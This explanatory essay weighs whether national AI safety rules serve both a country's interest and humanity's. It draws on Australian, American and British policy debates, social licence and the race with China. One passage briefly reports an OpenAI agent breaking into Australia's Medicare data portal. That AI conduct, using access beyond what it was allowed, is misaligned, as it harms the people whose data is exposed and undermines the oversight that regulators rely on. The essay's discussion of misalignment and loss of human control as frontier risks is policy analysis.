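# National interest and humanity's interest in AI governance: whether domestic safety rules serve both

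## What the question means

AI safety rules are binding duties on those who build or use artificial intelligence, such as testing a system before release, reporting incidents, or managing risks they know about. Governments mostly write these rules country by country, but the firms they regulate sell across borders, and some of the dangers would cross borders too. The question is whether a country that adopts an AI safety rule gains from it, gives something up for the world's benefit, or does both.

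A country's national interest is what is good for its people, including their safety, income and independence. Governments define it in different ways. In his 2026 speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese included secure jobs, national security, household power prices and artists' control of their own work among the things at stake. A leading domestic company's profits count only to the extent that they reach the public, so a rule can cost a domestic developer money and still serve the nation. Humanity's interest is what is good for people everywhere, including those not yet born. Benefits to one country count towards it, but the two interests can conflict when a rule affects people whom the national interest leaves out.

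A country might require developers to check whether a new model can help an attacker break into hospital networks, and to block that use before release. An attack that shuts the country's hospitals hurts its patients, so the domestic benefits alone may justify the rule. If developers release the safer model everywhere, hospitals abroad benefit too, and the rule serves both the national interest and humanity's.

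Suppose a country with one per cent of the world's people makes its only frontier developer (a maker of the most capable general-purpose models) delay a release for six months to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In this invented example, the delay costs the country $1 billion and prevents an expected $20 billion of damage, spread evenly over the world's population. The country's share of the benefit is $200 million, so it is $800 million worse off. Everyone else gains $19.8 billion and pays nothing. A government would adopt this rule if it counted the effects on everybody, but not if it counted only its own people.

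### Social licence

The argument that safety rules bring enough domestic benefit to justify them relies on the idea of a social licence, the continuing public acceptance an industry needs to operate, beyond its legal permits. The term was in use well before it was applied to AI. In *AI Safety Forum* (2026), a speech he gave as Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton called AI's social licence "precarious" and said safety is what enables the technology's use.

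The idea of a social licence became popular in mining, where companies had learned that a government permit did not guarantee a working mine. Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive, had watched local communities, sometimes helped by international campaign groups, disrupt projects that central government backed. At a World Bank conference in March 1997, he told the industry that it needed a social licence as well as government approval. According to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, he has since described approval as having two tracks, a permit from the government and the support of local communities and their allies. Joyce and Thomson (2000), writing for the mining industry in *Earning a Social Licence to Operate*, gave the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea, which had to close in the late 1980s, as an early case of "social risk".

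Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that Cooney did not coin the term, though many accounts credit him with it. A Shell director used the phrase in a speech in June 1996, and the head of National Australia Bank used it that August, both as if their listeners already knew it. A British inquiry into the future of companies had used "licence to operate" in the same sense in 1995. Its programme director told Vanclay that he first heard of the idea in 1992, from a former BP executive who said it was in common use in the extractive industries. This evidence fits fairly well with the common account that the idea developed in mining and oil.

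Cooney was describing the power communities had to stop a mine. Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, traces how the phrase then came to mean something like a moral demand that a company *ought* to have acceptance before it operates. People still switch between the two meanings. Evidence can refute the prediction that AI will not spread without public acceptance, but adoption figures cannot settle the moral question of whether it should.

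The concept of social licence moved from minerals to data with care.data, a scheme to extract patients' records from family doctors in England, partly for research. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) uses the concept to explain why the scheme ran into trouble. A 2012 Act gave the scheme a legal basis, and doctors' contracts obliged them to hand over the data unless a patient opted out. NHS England, which ran the scheme, announced it in a leaflet addressed to households that described the benefits of sharing data but left out the risks and contained no opt-out form. In February 2014, within weeks of the start of the publicity campaign, NHS England suspended the scheme because of strong public and professional concern. Its sponsors eventually abandoned it, according to *The social licence for data-intensive health research* (Muller, Kalkman and colleagues,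 2021).

By 2021 writers on financial technology were applying the term to AI, and industry now has its own version. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella warned that AI companies would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless their products improved people's lives, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026).

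A scheme can have legal permission without a social licence, as Care.data did. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), the paper on financial technology, points out that a public authority issues a legal licence at a given moment, while the people affected keep revising a social one.

A social licence is harder to distinguish from trust. Muller and colleagues define a social licence for health research as society's approval of an activity because it trusts the activity to match its values and expectations. On that definition, trust is the usual reason for the approval but is separate from it. In practice, one can exist without the other. A patient may trust her hospital's diagnostic software and still oppose the data centre planned beside her house. An office worker may use a chatbot every day because the job requires it, yet trust it very little. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence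 of a social licence. Good performance is not enough either if, as Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cooperation and durable policy depend on whether the public recognises a system's authority as legitimate.

Critics object to the concept of a social licence on several grounds. Nobody formally grants one, and Breakey lists the questions this raises. Whose acceptance counts, the neighbours' or that of distant campaigners? How widespread must it be when a community is split between families who need jobs and people who want to protect a river? What should a regulator do once the licence is lost? These questions are hard to answer for a mine, which has a fixed location, and harder for an AI model, which has users in many countries and affects people who never use it.

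Another weakness of social licence is that it is hard to measure. Vanclay, who defends the concept, regards it as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure. He argues that open protest shows a project lacks a social licence, but the absence of protest does not show that it has one. A government's claim that its rules strengthen AI's social licence is therefore hard to check, and anyone checking it has to rely on proxies such as surveys, usage figures or counts of blocked projects.

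A company can also use the idea of a social licence for public relations. It can mention a certificate and a town-hall meeting, declare that it holds a social licence, and use the declaration to head off binding rules. Breakey also describes a more honest but equally shallow version, in which managers ask only how much misconduct the public will tolerate before it acts. Industry makes the opposite complaint, that the concept gives power to whoever protests loudest and leaves investors without stable law to plan around. Safety rules answer part of that complaint because they put society's expectations in writing.

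Australia's government has stretched the term further. Albanese said in July 2026 that "we can determine AI's social licence", because data centres need Australian land and energy. A release on his website that month quoted Charlton on a "clear and enforceable social licence for AI". Taken literally, this reverses the idea, since Cooney needed the phrase because government approval had not been enough. A more charitable reading is that a government can write and enforce the terms on which the public might accept AI, while the public still decides whether to accept it. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) points out that a social licence is not legally binding, but that enforceable obligations are often a key component of one.

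### Everyday harms and frontier risks

A government also learns little from public acceptance about dangers the public has not yet seen. Everyday harms are damage from ordinary uses of AI, such as fraud, unfair decisions or unsafe advice. Frontier risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including major cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Charlton made much the same distinction between "two horizons" of safety. His near horizon covers chatbots that expose children to unsuitable material, unsafe medical devices, harmful surveillance of workers, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. His far horizon covers systems that act with less and less human oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots' influence on what millions of people believe, and above all misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not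 intend.

A rule against one kind of danger may do nothing about the other. For example, the right to have a person review an automated decision can help a welfare claimant whose payments a faulty algorithm has stopped, but it doesn't make it harder to misuse a model to design a pathogen. A country could therefore pass many safety rules, and win public confidence with them, without reducing its exposure to frontier risks.

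The evidence for everyday harms and frontier risks also differs. Everyday harms produce complaints, court cases and accident records, which consumer law has long experience handling. Charlton argued that governments must respond to frontier risks they "cannot yet fully evidence", because by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to act.

Everyday harms from AI and frontier risks differ partly in where they fall. Everyday harms mostly affect people in the country where the system is used, so that country's government has a plain reason to prevent them. Damage from a frontier model might occur anywhere, but a major cyberattack on hospitals, for example, is a frontier risk whose victims may all live in one country.

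### Countries that build, host and use AI

How a rule benefits or burdens a country depends heavily on the country's place in the AI industry. Very few countries build frontier AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found only seven with a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. When a country that builds frontier AI regulates developers, the burden falls on its own companies, which may lose sales or technical ground to a foreign rival. Its law also applies where the model is made, so much of the added safety extends to users in other countries.

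More countries host the data centres in which AI runs. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) checked the websites of six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found 101 "cloud regions", or clusters of linked data centres, that offered the graphics chips AI depends on. They were spread across 30 countries, but the United States and China combined had 49 of them. A later Oxford count, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train new models. Counts of locations understate the concentration because they ignore size. According to a 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025.

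A country that hosts data centers gains investment and construction work, but its residents may face higher power bills and more competition for water. Hosting also gives the country some power over AI developers, because a state can enforce rules more easily on hardware inside its borders than on a company abroad, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain. That power is limited because a developer that dislikes one country's terms can look for another site. The Carnegie paper describes Gulf states advertising their energy and capital to attract such projects.

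Most countries mainly use AI built abroad, and some use it heavily. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI. Singapore had 63.4 per cent, and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3 per cent. A country that relies on foreign AI wants it to be cheap, safe and reliably available. Strict duties on developers do it little harm because the developers are foreign, but it struggles to impose duties on foreign companies unless its market is as large as the European Union's. It also depends on decisions made in other countries. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) cites a United States order that restricted Anthropic's most advanced models as proof that Europe could lose access overnight.

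A country can have more than one of these roles, and its roles can change. The United States has all three. Australia is a middle power, a country with diplomatic and economic weight that does not lead frontier development. It uses AI, hosts some data centres and hopes to build more of the technology itself. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* (2026), Charlton described the choice as building an AI industry or permanently renting the capability from abroad. Australia's ambition to build makes its national interest harder to estimate, because a rule that suits it as a user of AI may not suit it if it becomes a builder.

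### Three positions

Australia's government has argued most explicitly that safety rules serve the country that makes them. It says that rules win public consent, which leads people, firms and public bodies to use AI regularly, and that this wider use brings growth. Others put competitive advantage first and hold that rules slow a country's developers and users, a view the present United States government leans toward. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes the outcome they fear, in which countries that fail to deploy AI at scale lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty to those that succeed. Both positions judge rules by the national interest. Supporters of the third position say this is too narrow a guide to a risk all countries face, because a government that considers only its own people will do too little to prevent harm to everyone else.

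## The case that safety rules serve the country that makes them

Charlton, the Australian assistant minister, makes the fullest version of this argument. In July 2026 he told a safety conference in Sydney that he wanted to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals". He starts from low public trust in AI. As long as distrust holds back use, he argued, the trade-off between regulation and innovation is "smaller than you might think", because the better AI systems avoid harm, the more people will use them.

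He made a stronger claim when the journalist Karen Middleton interviewed him for *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026), saying of regulation and opportunity, "You have to do both together, or you will achieve neither." This means a country can't get much out of AI unless it makes AI safe. An episode in the same article counts against that. The Australian government at first tried to ban public servants from using personal AI accounts for work, but gave up because so many were already doing it. AI can evidently spread for some time without safeguards, so the weaker claim is more defensible: good rules reduce a country's gains from AI less than they appear to, and some may not reduce them at all.

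When the government announced six duties for frontier developers on 10 November 2026, it said they would build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Charlton's speeches contain five claims about how that might happen, and each could be true or false on its own:

1. Safety rules raise public trust in AI.
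2. People and firms that trust AI use it more.
3. Wider use makes the country richer.
4. Rules prevent incidents that would provoke a backlash and harsher rules later.
5. Settled rules give investors certainty.

The claims about trust, use and growth form a single argument, which fails if any of them is false. Safety rules could also bring the same benefit by avoiding a backlash or by giving investors certainty, and either effect could justify a rule that did nothing to make people like AI.

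### From trust to growth

Charlton told business leaders at the AFR AI Summit that trust produces growth rather than coming at its expense, and that it is an input to invest in as deliberately as chips, skills or power. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, at the launch of a think tank's research in May 2026, he said that making AI safe would increase adoption.

A rule can only raise trust if people know about it and expect someone to enforce it. Experts whom the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, brought to Canberra that month asked for "visible safeguards". The rule must also address something people were worried about. This is a problem for Charlton's argument, because safety is only part of his own explanation for Australians' distrust. He said at the AFR summit that they feel technology is "being done to them rather than for them", with the benefits going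 to a few very large companies overseas while the harms to jobs, privacy and power bills stay at home. A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities does nothing about that. Charlton accepts this when he says that sharing the benefits and having a domestic AI industry also build trust. Safety rules would therefore account for only part of the gain he expects.

Greater trust will increase the use of AI only if distrust is what keeps people from using it. Someone who avoids AI because she has no training in it, or no task it would help with, won't start using it just because parliament has passed a law.

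More use of AI may not be a good thing. In 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, said that more people needed to use AI and that this required building trust. *The Government Says More People Need to Use AI* (2024), a reply published in Nspirement, called public distrust "entirely reasonable" given how often the systems made mistakes. It warned of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is smarter than it is, and argued that a government could regulate AI without urging people to use it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the objection still applies whenever a rule makes people trust AI more than its reliability warrants, because both use and harm then go up. Charlton's argument withstands this objection only when the rule improves the systems as well as increasing trust in them.

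Charlton's argument about growth draws on Jeffrey Ding, author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, who argues that technological leadership depends on how well a society absorbs and applies inventions, as well as on making them. In the early 2026 *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Charlton gave the example of radiologists whose diagnostic accuracy had risen by more than 45 per cent with software from the Australian company Harrison.ai.

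Harrison.ai is Australian, but Australia buys much of its AI from abroad. In *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, Charlton roughly estimated that of each dollar a customer spends on AI, about 10 cents goes to energy, less than 10 cents to infrastructure, 20 to 30 cents to chips, and the largest share to the company that owns the model. He guessed that Australia already imports $5 billion to $8 billion of AI services, more than it earns from exporting wheat. Wider use of imported AI therefore adds to national income only what users gain beyond what they pay foreign suppliers. Firms normally gain something, or they would stop paying, but a supplier with few rivals could take much of that gain by raising its prices. This is part of Charlton's case for building a domestic AI industry, which safety rules alone don't create.

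If any step between safety rules and growth is weak, the economic gain is smaller. Suppose that a rule persuades an extra 10 per cent of adults to trust AI, that one in five of them starts using it regularly, and that each extra percentage point of regular users adds 0.05 per cent to national income. In an economy of $2 trillion, the rule adds $2 billion a year. If all three of these invented effects are half as large, it adds $250 million.

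### Avoiding a backlash

Charlton told the HTI symposium that moving unpredictably, "from enthusiasm to backlash, from light touch to over-correction", was a deeper risk than moving too slowly. His main evidence comes from data centres. At the AFR summit he said that legislators in at least eleven American states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new ones, and that local opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. He thought much of that opposition was well founded. In PJM, the largest American electricity market, the typical family faced paying about $70 a month more for electricity by 2028 because of demand it hadn't created. He also told Walker that Ireland stopped new data centres around Dublin once data centres were using 15 per cent of the grid's power, and that Singapore rushed in and then had to halt applications.

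Australia's government responded early in the building boom by setting expectations for data centre developers. It expects them to bring new renewable power, pay their full share of grid costs, consult local communities properly and not draw on local water supplies. Charlton said people had told him this would scare off investment. He answered that the rules "are what makes the investment durable".

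On this argument, a rule works like insurance and is worth having if it costs less than the backlash it can be expected to prevent, even if it makes nobody keener on AI. If a rule costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion backlash from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, it saves $150 million a year on average. If it cuts the chance only to 4 per cent, it saves $50 million and isn't worth the money on these grounds.

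A safety rule protects against a public backlash only if it works. A well-publicised but useless rule might raise trust in AI for a few years, but more people would then be relying on AI when something went wrong, and they would have better reason to be angry. A government worried about a backlash might therefore choose a different rule from a government that cared only about trust.

The data centre cases show that public anger can stop construction where residents can lobby a council or a state legislature. But residents were angry about power bills, water and nearby noise, which had little to do with what the models could do. The cases alone don't show that a dangerous model would provoke the same reaction, or that imposing duties on its developer would prevent it.

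In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties. The government also accepted a review's recommendations, which included considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. As recently as May, Charlton had been explaining why Australia didn't need a central AI regulator. The government's response is more striking because Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor.

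Albanese had already promised mandatory standards in July, before his government knew of the breach, and a criminal offence for serious negligence may simply be a sensible law, so not all of this was clearly the over-correction Charlton had warned about. An earlier duty to report incidents would have shortened the three months of silence, but it might not have prevented the break-in. The episode does support the political part of the argument, that even a small incident can quickly change what a government is willing to do.

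Albanese has given another reason to make rules early. In a passage that Middleton quotes, he said Australia can't reopen negotiations after companies "have built whatever they want, wherever they want". He pointed to social media, where he thinks governments waited a decade too long. But the technology scholar David Collingridge described a drawback of early rules almost 50 years ago, and The Conversation's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* applies it to AI. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody can foresee which changes it will need. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. A government that acts early to avoid a backlash therefore has to guess which incident would cause it.

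### Certainty for investors

Walker suggested to Charlton that Australia is slow, citing Carnegie Endowment estimates that a new data centre takes about 22.5 months to get power in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 33 in Australia. Charlton replied that predictability matters too, because a developer that knows how long approval will take can time its chip deliveries to match, whereas one stuck waiting on an application has expensive hardware sitting idle. He said a country's stability matters more than its land, power or water to an investor putting $50 billion into one site. For firms that use AI, the government's AI plan, in the part published as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promises targeted protections that give businesses "confidence to adopt AI responsibly".

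This argument depends only on the rules being clear and investors expecting them to last. It works even if the public doesn't trust AI and the rules don't make it safer. That is a strength but also a problem, because a firm promise never to regulate would give investors certainty too. Charlton would have to answer that voters would eventually force a government to break such a promise. That is convincing for data centres, which their neighbours notice every day, but less so for model testing, because few voters will notice its absence until something goes wrong.

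The government also wants flexibility, which conflicts with certainty. Charlton told the HTI symposium that a single AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed", but a rule that ministers keep updating is hard to plan around. In October 2026 he outlined a way to have both, described in the Russian-language report *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). He thought voluntary codes were often too weak when companies were under competitive pressure, and detailed rules were likely to become outdated with each generation of models. Under his approach, the law would set a standard for how a company finds, tests, reports and manages its own risks, much as workplace safety law and banking supervision do. The duty would stay the same as the risks changed. A developer would know years ahead that it had to test its models, though perhaps not what result would allow it to release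 one.

So far Australia has offered investors little of this certainty. The legal scholars writing in *The Conversation* agreed with Charlton that predictability matters for innovation, and criticised the government for failing to provide it. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* reports that the government had dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation. The duties announced in November still had no start date, draft text or threshold for which models they would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

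### American and British versions

The argument takes a different form in a country that builds frontier models. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, makes it mostly with foreign markets in mind. In a speech covered in CyberScoop's *Sen. Mark Kelly*, he called for "clear enforceable standards" on civil rights and privacy, and for laws that keep the technology safe, because "American leadership doesn't happen by accident". Under his plan, outside bodies and government agencies would rigorously test American models. He argued that strong safeguards would set American AI apart from Chinese and Russian AI, and that if the United States wrote the rules first, its allies might work within them.

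Kelly's version depends on foreign customers caring enough about safety to choose American models because of it. Many may not, since Charlton told Walker that Chinese models are spreading around the world because of their "huge cost advantage" and not necessarily because they are the best. Government departments, banks and hospitals may be more willing than other buyers to pay for proof of safety, so the argument could hold for part of the market. The claim about moving first looks weaker, since the European Union's AI Act was already coming into effect in 2025. Kelly himself was cautious about how much influence the United States would gain: "I think we'll have leverage there, I hope we do."

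British advocates say more about firms that might use AI. Lord Clement-Jones's *AI regulation does not stifle innovation* (2025) argues that many potential adopters hold back because they are unsure about liability, ethical limits and public acceptance. A hospital that doesn't know who pays when a diagnostic tool makes a mistake may reasonably decide against buying one. Clear liability rules could lead it to buy the tool even if public opinion stayed the same, so this link between rules and use is stronger than the one that depends on trust. Clement-Jones added that well-designed AI rules could push developers towards better products, just as environmental rules had encouraged cleaner technology.

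LabourList's *Trust, not speed, will decide whether Britain's AI ambitions succeed* (2026) argued in January that public trust collapses when it is unclear who is accountable. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had by then opened an investigation into X over sexual images that X's chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. In a June debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond complained that the government was still taking a "wait and see" approach and asked for a single AI bill covering every sector.

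Other British arguments are about assurance, meaning independent checks that a system does what its maker says. Speakers at an industry conference described in techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) wanted "justified trust" based on scientific testing. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), the former prime minister told a summit in February 2026 that frontier companies were testing their models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and that this built trust in the public sector. Clement-Jones had complained that the institute had "no regulatory teeth". If voluntary testing already builds trust, that is a stronger argument for testing than for making it compulsory. Charlton's point about competitive pressure is the natural reply, because a company that tests voluntarily can stop when a rival gets ahead.

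### What the position does not claim

Nobody quoted here thinks that every safety rule helps. Albanese said in July 2026 that trying to legislate for every possible risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. Clement-Jones wants broad principles and opposes heavy prescription. In 2024 the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, welcomed the government's work on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI as a step towards an "appropriately balanced" strategy. Charlton himself said the trade-off was small "at this stage" in AI's development. If low trust keeps the trade-off small, it should grow as trust improves, and a rule that is a net benefit now might not be one in ten years.

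People who worry about the world as a whole also use this argument, although it doesn't claim that what is good for one country is good for the world. In May 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety sent ministers an open letter from hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens, arguing that Australia had to act on safety to seize AI's opportunities. The campaign's release, EIN Presswire's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), begins with trust and productivity and only later mentions the danger of someone using AI to develop bioweapons. That is a reasonable way to write to an industry minister, but the productivity argument would apply just as well to a rule that did nothing about bioweapons.

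Charlton does recognise shared dangers. He told the Sydney conference that frontier risks were "global challenges best tackled through collective efforts from middle powers", and mentioned agreements to share testing methods with Britain and Canada. He also said that Australia's AI Safety Institute would shape international governance "in Australia's interests". Walker presses him on whether hosting data centres will earn Australia much money, whether domestic computing power merely shifts the country's dependence to Taiwanese chips, and how Australia would keep its access to frontier models, but never asks what happens when Australia's interests conflict with the world's safety.

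The conflict was implicit when Walker asked Charlton how much of the world's AI computing power he would like to see in Australia. Charlton wanted as much as possible, provided that it didn't raise power prices, harm local communities, or take drinking water or land needed for housing, and that it brought the country prosperity and sovereignty. These conditions all protect or benefit Australians, but a data centre could meet them while a foreign developer used it to train a model that was dangerous to everyone. The duties proposed in November might cover that developer, since they would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, but the government would need a reason to enforce them even when Australia stood to lose the investment.

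## The case for putting competitive advantage first

Business leaders would warn a government facing that choice that the developer could go elsewhere. Bran Black runs the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies. His *Over-regulation would strangle Australia's AI ambitions* (2026) appeared in July, the same week Albanese outlined his plans for AI. Black called AI "fundamentally an investment race" and argued that bad rules wouldn't stop AI but would push investment and jobs away. He named India, Canada and the United States among the countries that could win them.

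Black worries about where companies put their money and staff. People in Washington apply the same reasoning to which country leads frontier AI, where the stakes are higher. In both places, people who put competitive advantage first judge a safety rule mainly by what their country would lose to countries that don't adopt it.

### What a lead is worth

Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman, made the American argument in April 2026, in remarks the House Oversight Committee published as *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). He said the nations that master AI first will have significant economic and military advantages, and that the dominant nation will largely decide the rules everyone else follows "for generations to come". If the United States fell behind, it would have to import AI on terms set by others. Countries that rely on American models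 are already in this position, as they found when the US government limited foreign access to some of those models in June 2026.

Cyber power is the most concrete case. The first country with a model that excels at finding software flaws can fix the systems that run its own hospitals, banks and power grids before anyone else knows about the flaws. It can also use them to break into other countries' systems.

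Latecomers to most industries can catch up by copying, but this may be harder in AI because the best models increasingly help to build their successors. Suppose that one country is a year ahead of another and both progress along the same path. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the same one-year gap makes them sixteen times as capable. If the leader then paused for six months, its advantage would fall from sixteen times to four. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a leader loses more of its advantage by pausing when progress is fast, which is also when safety researchers most want a pause.

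The evidence that latecomers can't recover is weaker. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps by two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That same month, The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) described Chinese models as often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. A lead of a year or two is worth having, but even if Trump's figure is right, China has stayed within two years of the United States despite American limits on the chips it can buy.

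The argument also depends on who would take the lead. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Each side in such a race gains by moving faster and bears only part of the added risk, so a country that slows down alone gives up its advantage and still faces the danger from its rival.

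Those who fear a Chinese lead point to how China's government already uses AI. *The New AI Cold War*, published by Fox News, describes more than 200 million surveillance cameras and a predictive system that flagged Uyghur Muslims for detention without evidence of any crime. It adds that China exports this model of control to Asia, Africa and Latin America. If the leading country shapes how others use AI, people on those continents have a stake in which country leads, so the argument appeals to humanity's interest as well as America's. The argument fails, though, if the winner behaves no better, and the same article expresses fear that the United States would build similar systems at home in the name of defeating China.

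Even if all of this is right, it is an objection only to the United States slowing down alone. Someone can believe that the American lead matters a great deal and still want both countries to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that accepted much of the argument. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wanted to keep American restrictions on selling China advanced chips. But he also called for slower development, and said that slowing the whole world would require China's cooperation.

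### Early rules and economic growth

Collingridge's problem, that nobody can foresee which changes a young technology will need, is also a reason to delay regulation. A legislature that acts on a wrong forecast can repeal the law, but by then companies have organised themselves around it and competitors abroad have moved ahead. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, reports that the G20 countries agreed in August 2026 to the non-binding Carolina Principles. These urge governments to avoid creating new AI regulators, rely on existing sector-specific laws where possible, and reserve new rules for new, demonstrated harms.

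Townhall's example of a bad forecast is Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. It contrasted this with an estimate that AI-related activity had created about a million American jobs. Several of the five years remain, so it is too early to call Amodei wrong. But if Congress had legislated for mass unemployment in 2025, the law would so far have addressed a problem that hadn't occurred.

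Waiting for demonstrated harm before writing rules works well when the harm is small enough to learn from. If a bank's software turns down creditworthy applicants, they complain, a regulator investigates, and the next rule can address what went wrong. The harm from an engineered pathogen could be too large to justify waiting for it. The argument against early rules is therefore much stronger for everyday harms than for frontier risks.

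Growth might also make a country safer, since a richer country can afford better hospitals, cyber defences and regulators. Some uses of AI prevent harm directly. Black says Commonwealth Bank uses it to spot suspicious activity faster, and the mining company BHP and the builder Lendlease use it to make workplaces safer. A rule that delays these uses costs money and also allows some harm that AI would have prevented.

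Small losses of growth add up. If a rule cut the growth of a $2 trillion economy from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent a year, the economy would be about $25 billion a year smaller after a decade. That is roughly 300 times what Britain spends each year on its AI Security Institute, based on budget figures from the Associated Press (2026). The weakness of the argument is that a government with more money need not spend it on safety. The United States has the world's largest AI industry, but by the same figures it gives its testing body about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

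Growth also depends on public tolerance. In June 2026 a leader in The Economist, *The AI backlash is only getting started*, offered advice on handling the backlash. Even a government that cared only about its competitive position would have reason to want such advice, since local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Black himself writes that trust "is what makes AI adoption possible", and he supports the idea of Australian standards but worries about their detail. He and Charlton disagree less about whether rules can help than about how soon they start to do damage, which neither quantifies.

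### American policy

The White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", as Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes. The plan listed more than 90 policy actions on innovation, infrastructure and international leadership, but some of them also dealt with safety. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into understanding and controlling AI systems.

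In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) states that to win the AI race, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Trump complained of 50 different sets of rules, which he said were hardest on start-ups. He also said a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

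Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had to list the most burdensome laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except in areas such as child safety and states' own use of AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists deepfakes and transparency among the other subjects of state legislation. According to Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, the order left the future of scores of state laws uncertain.

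But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and three large states now have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster identified it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting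 in 2028.

These laws weaken Trump's point about start-ups, because their main duties fall on very large companies. They also partly support his complaint about a patchwork, since a developer will have 15 days to report an incident to California but only three to report it to New York.

Trump's own policy then moved some way towards testing. He was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. Lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) mentions fears that the draft would hurt American competitiveness. Trump told reporters only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's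 *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

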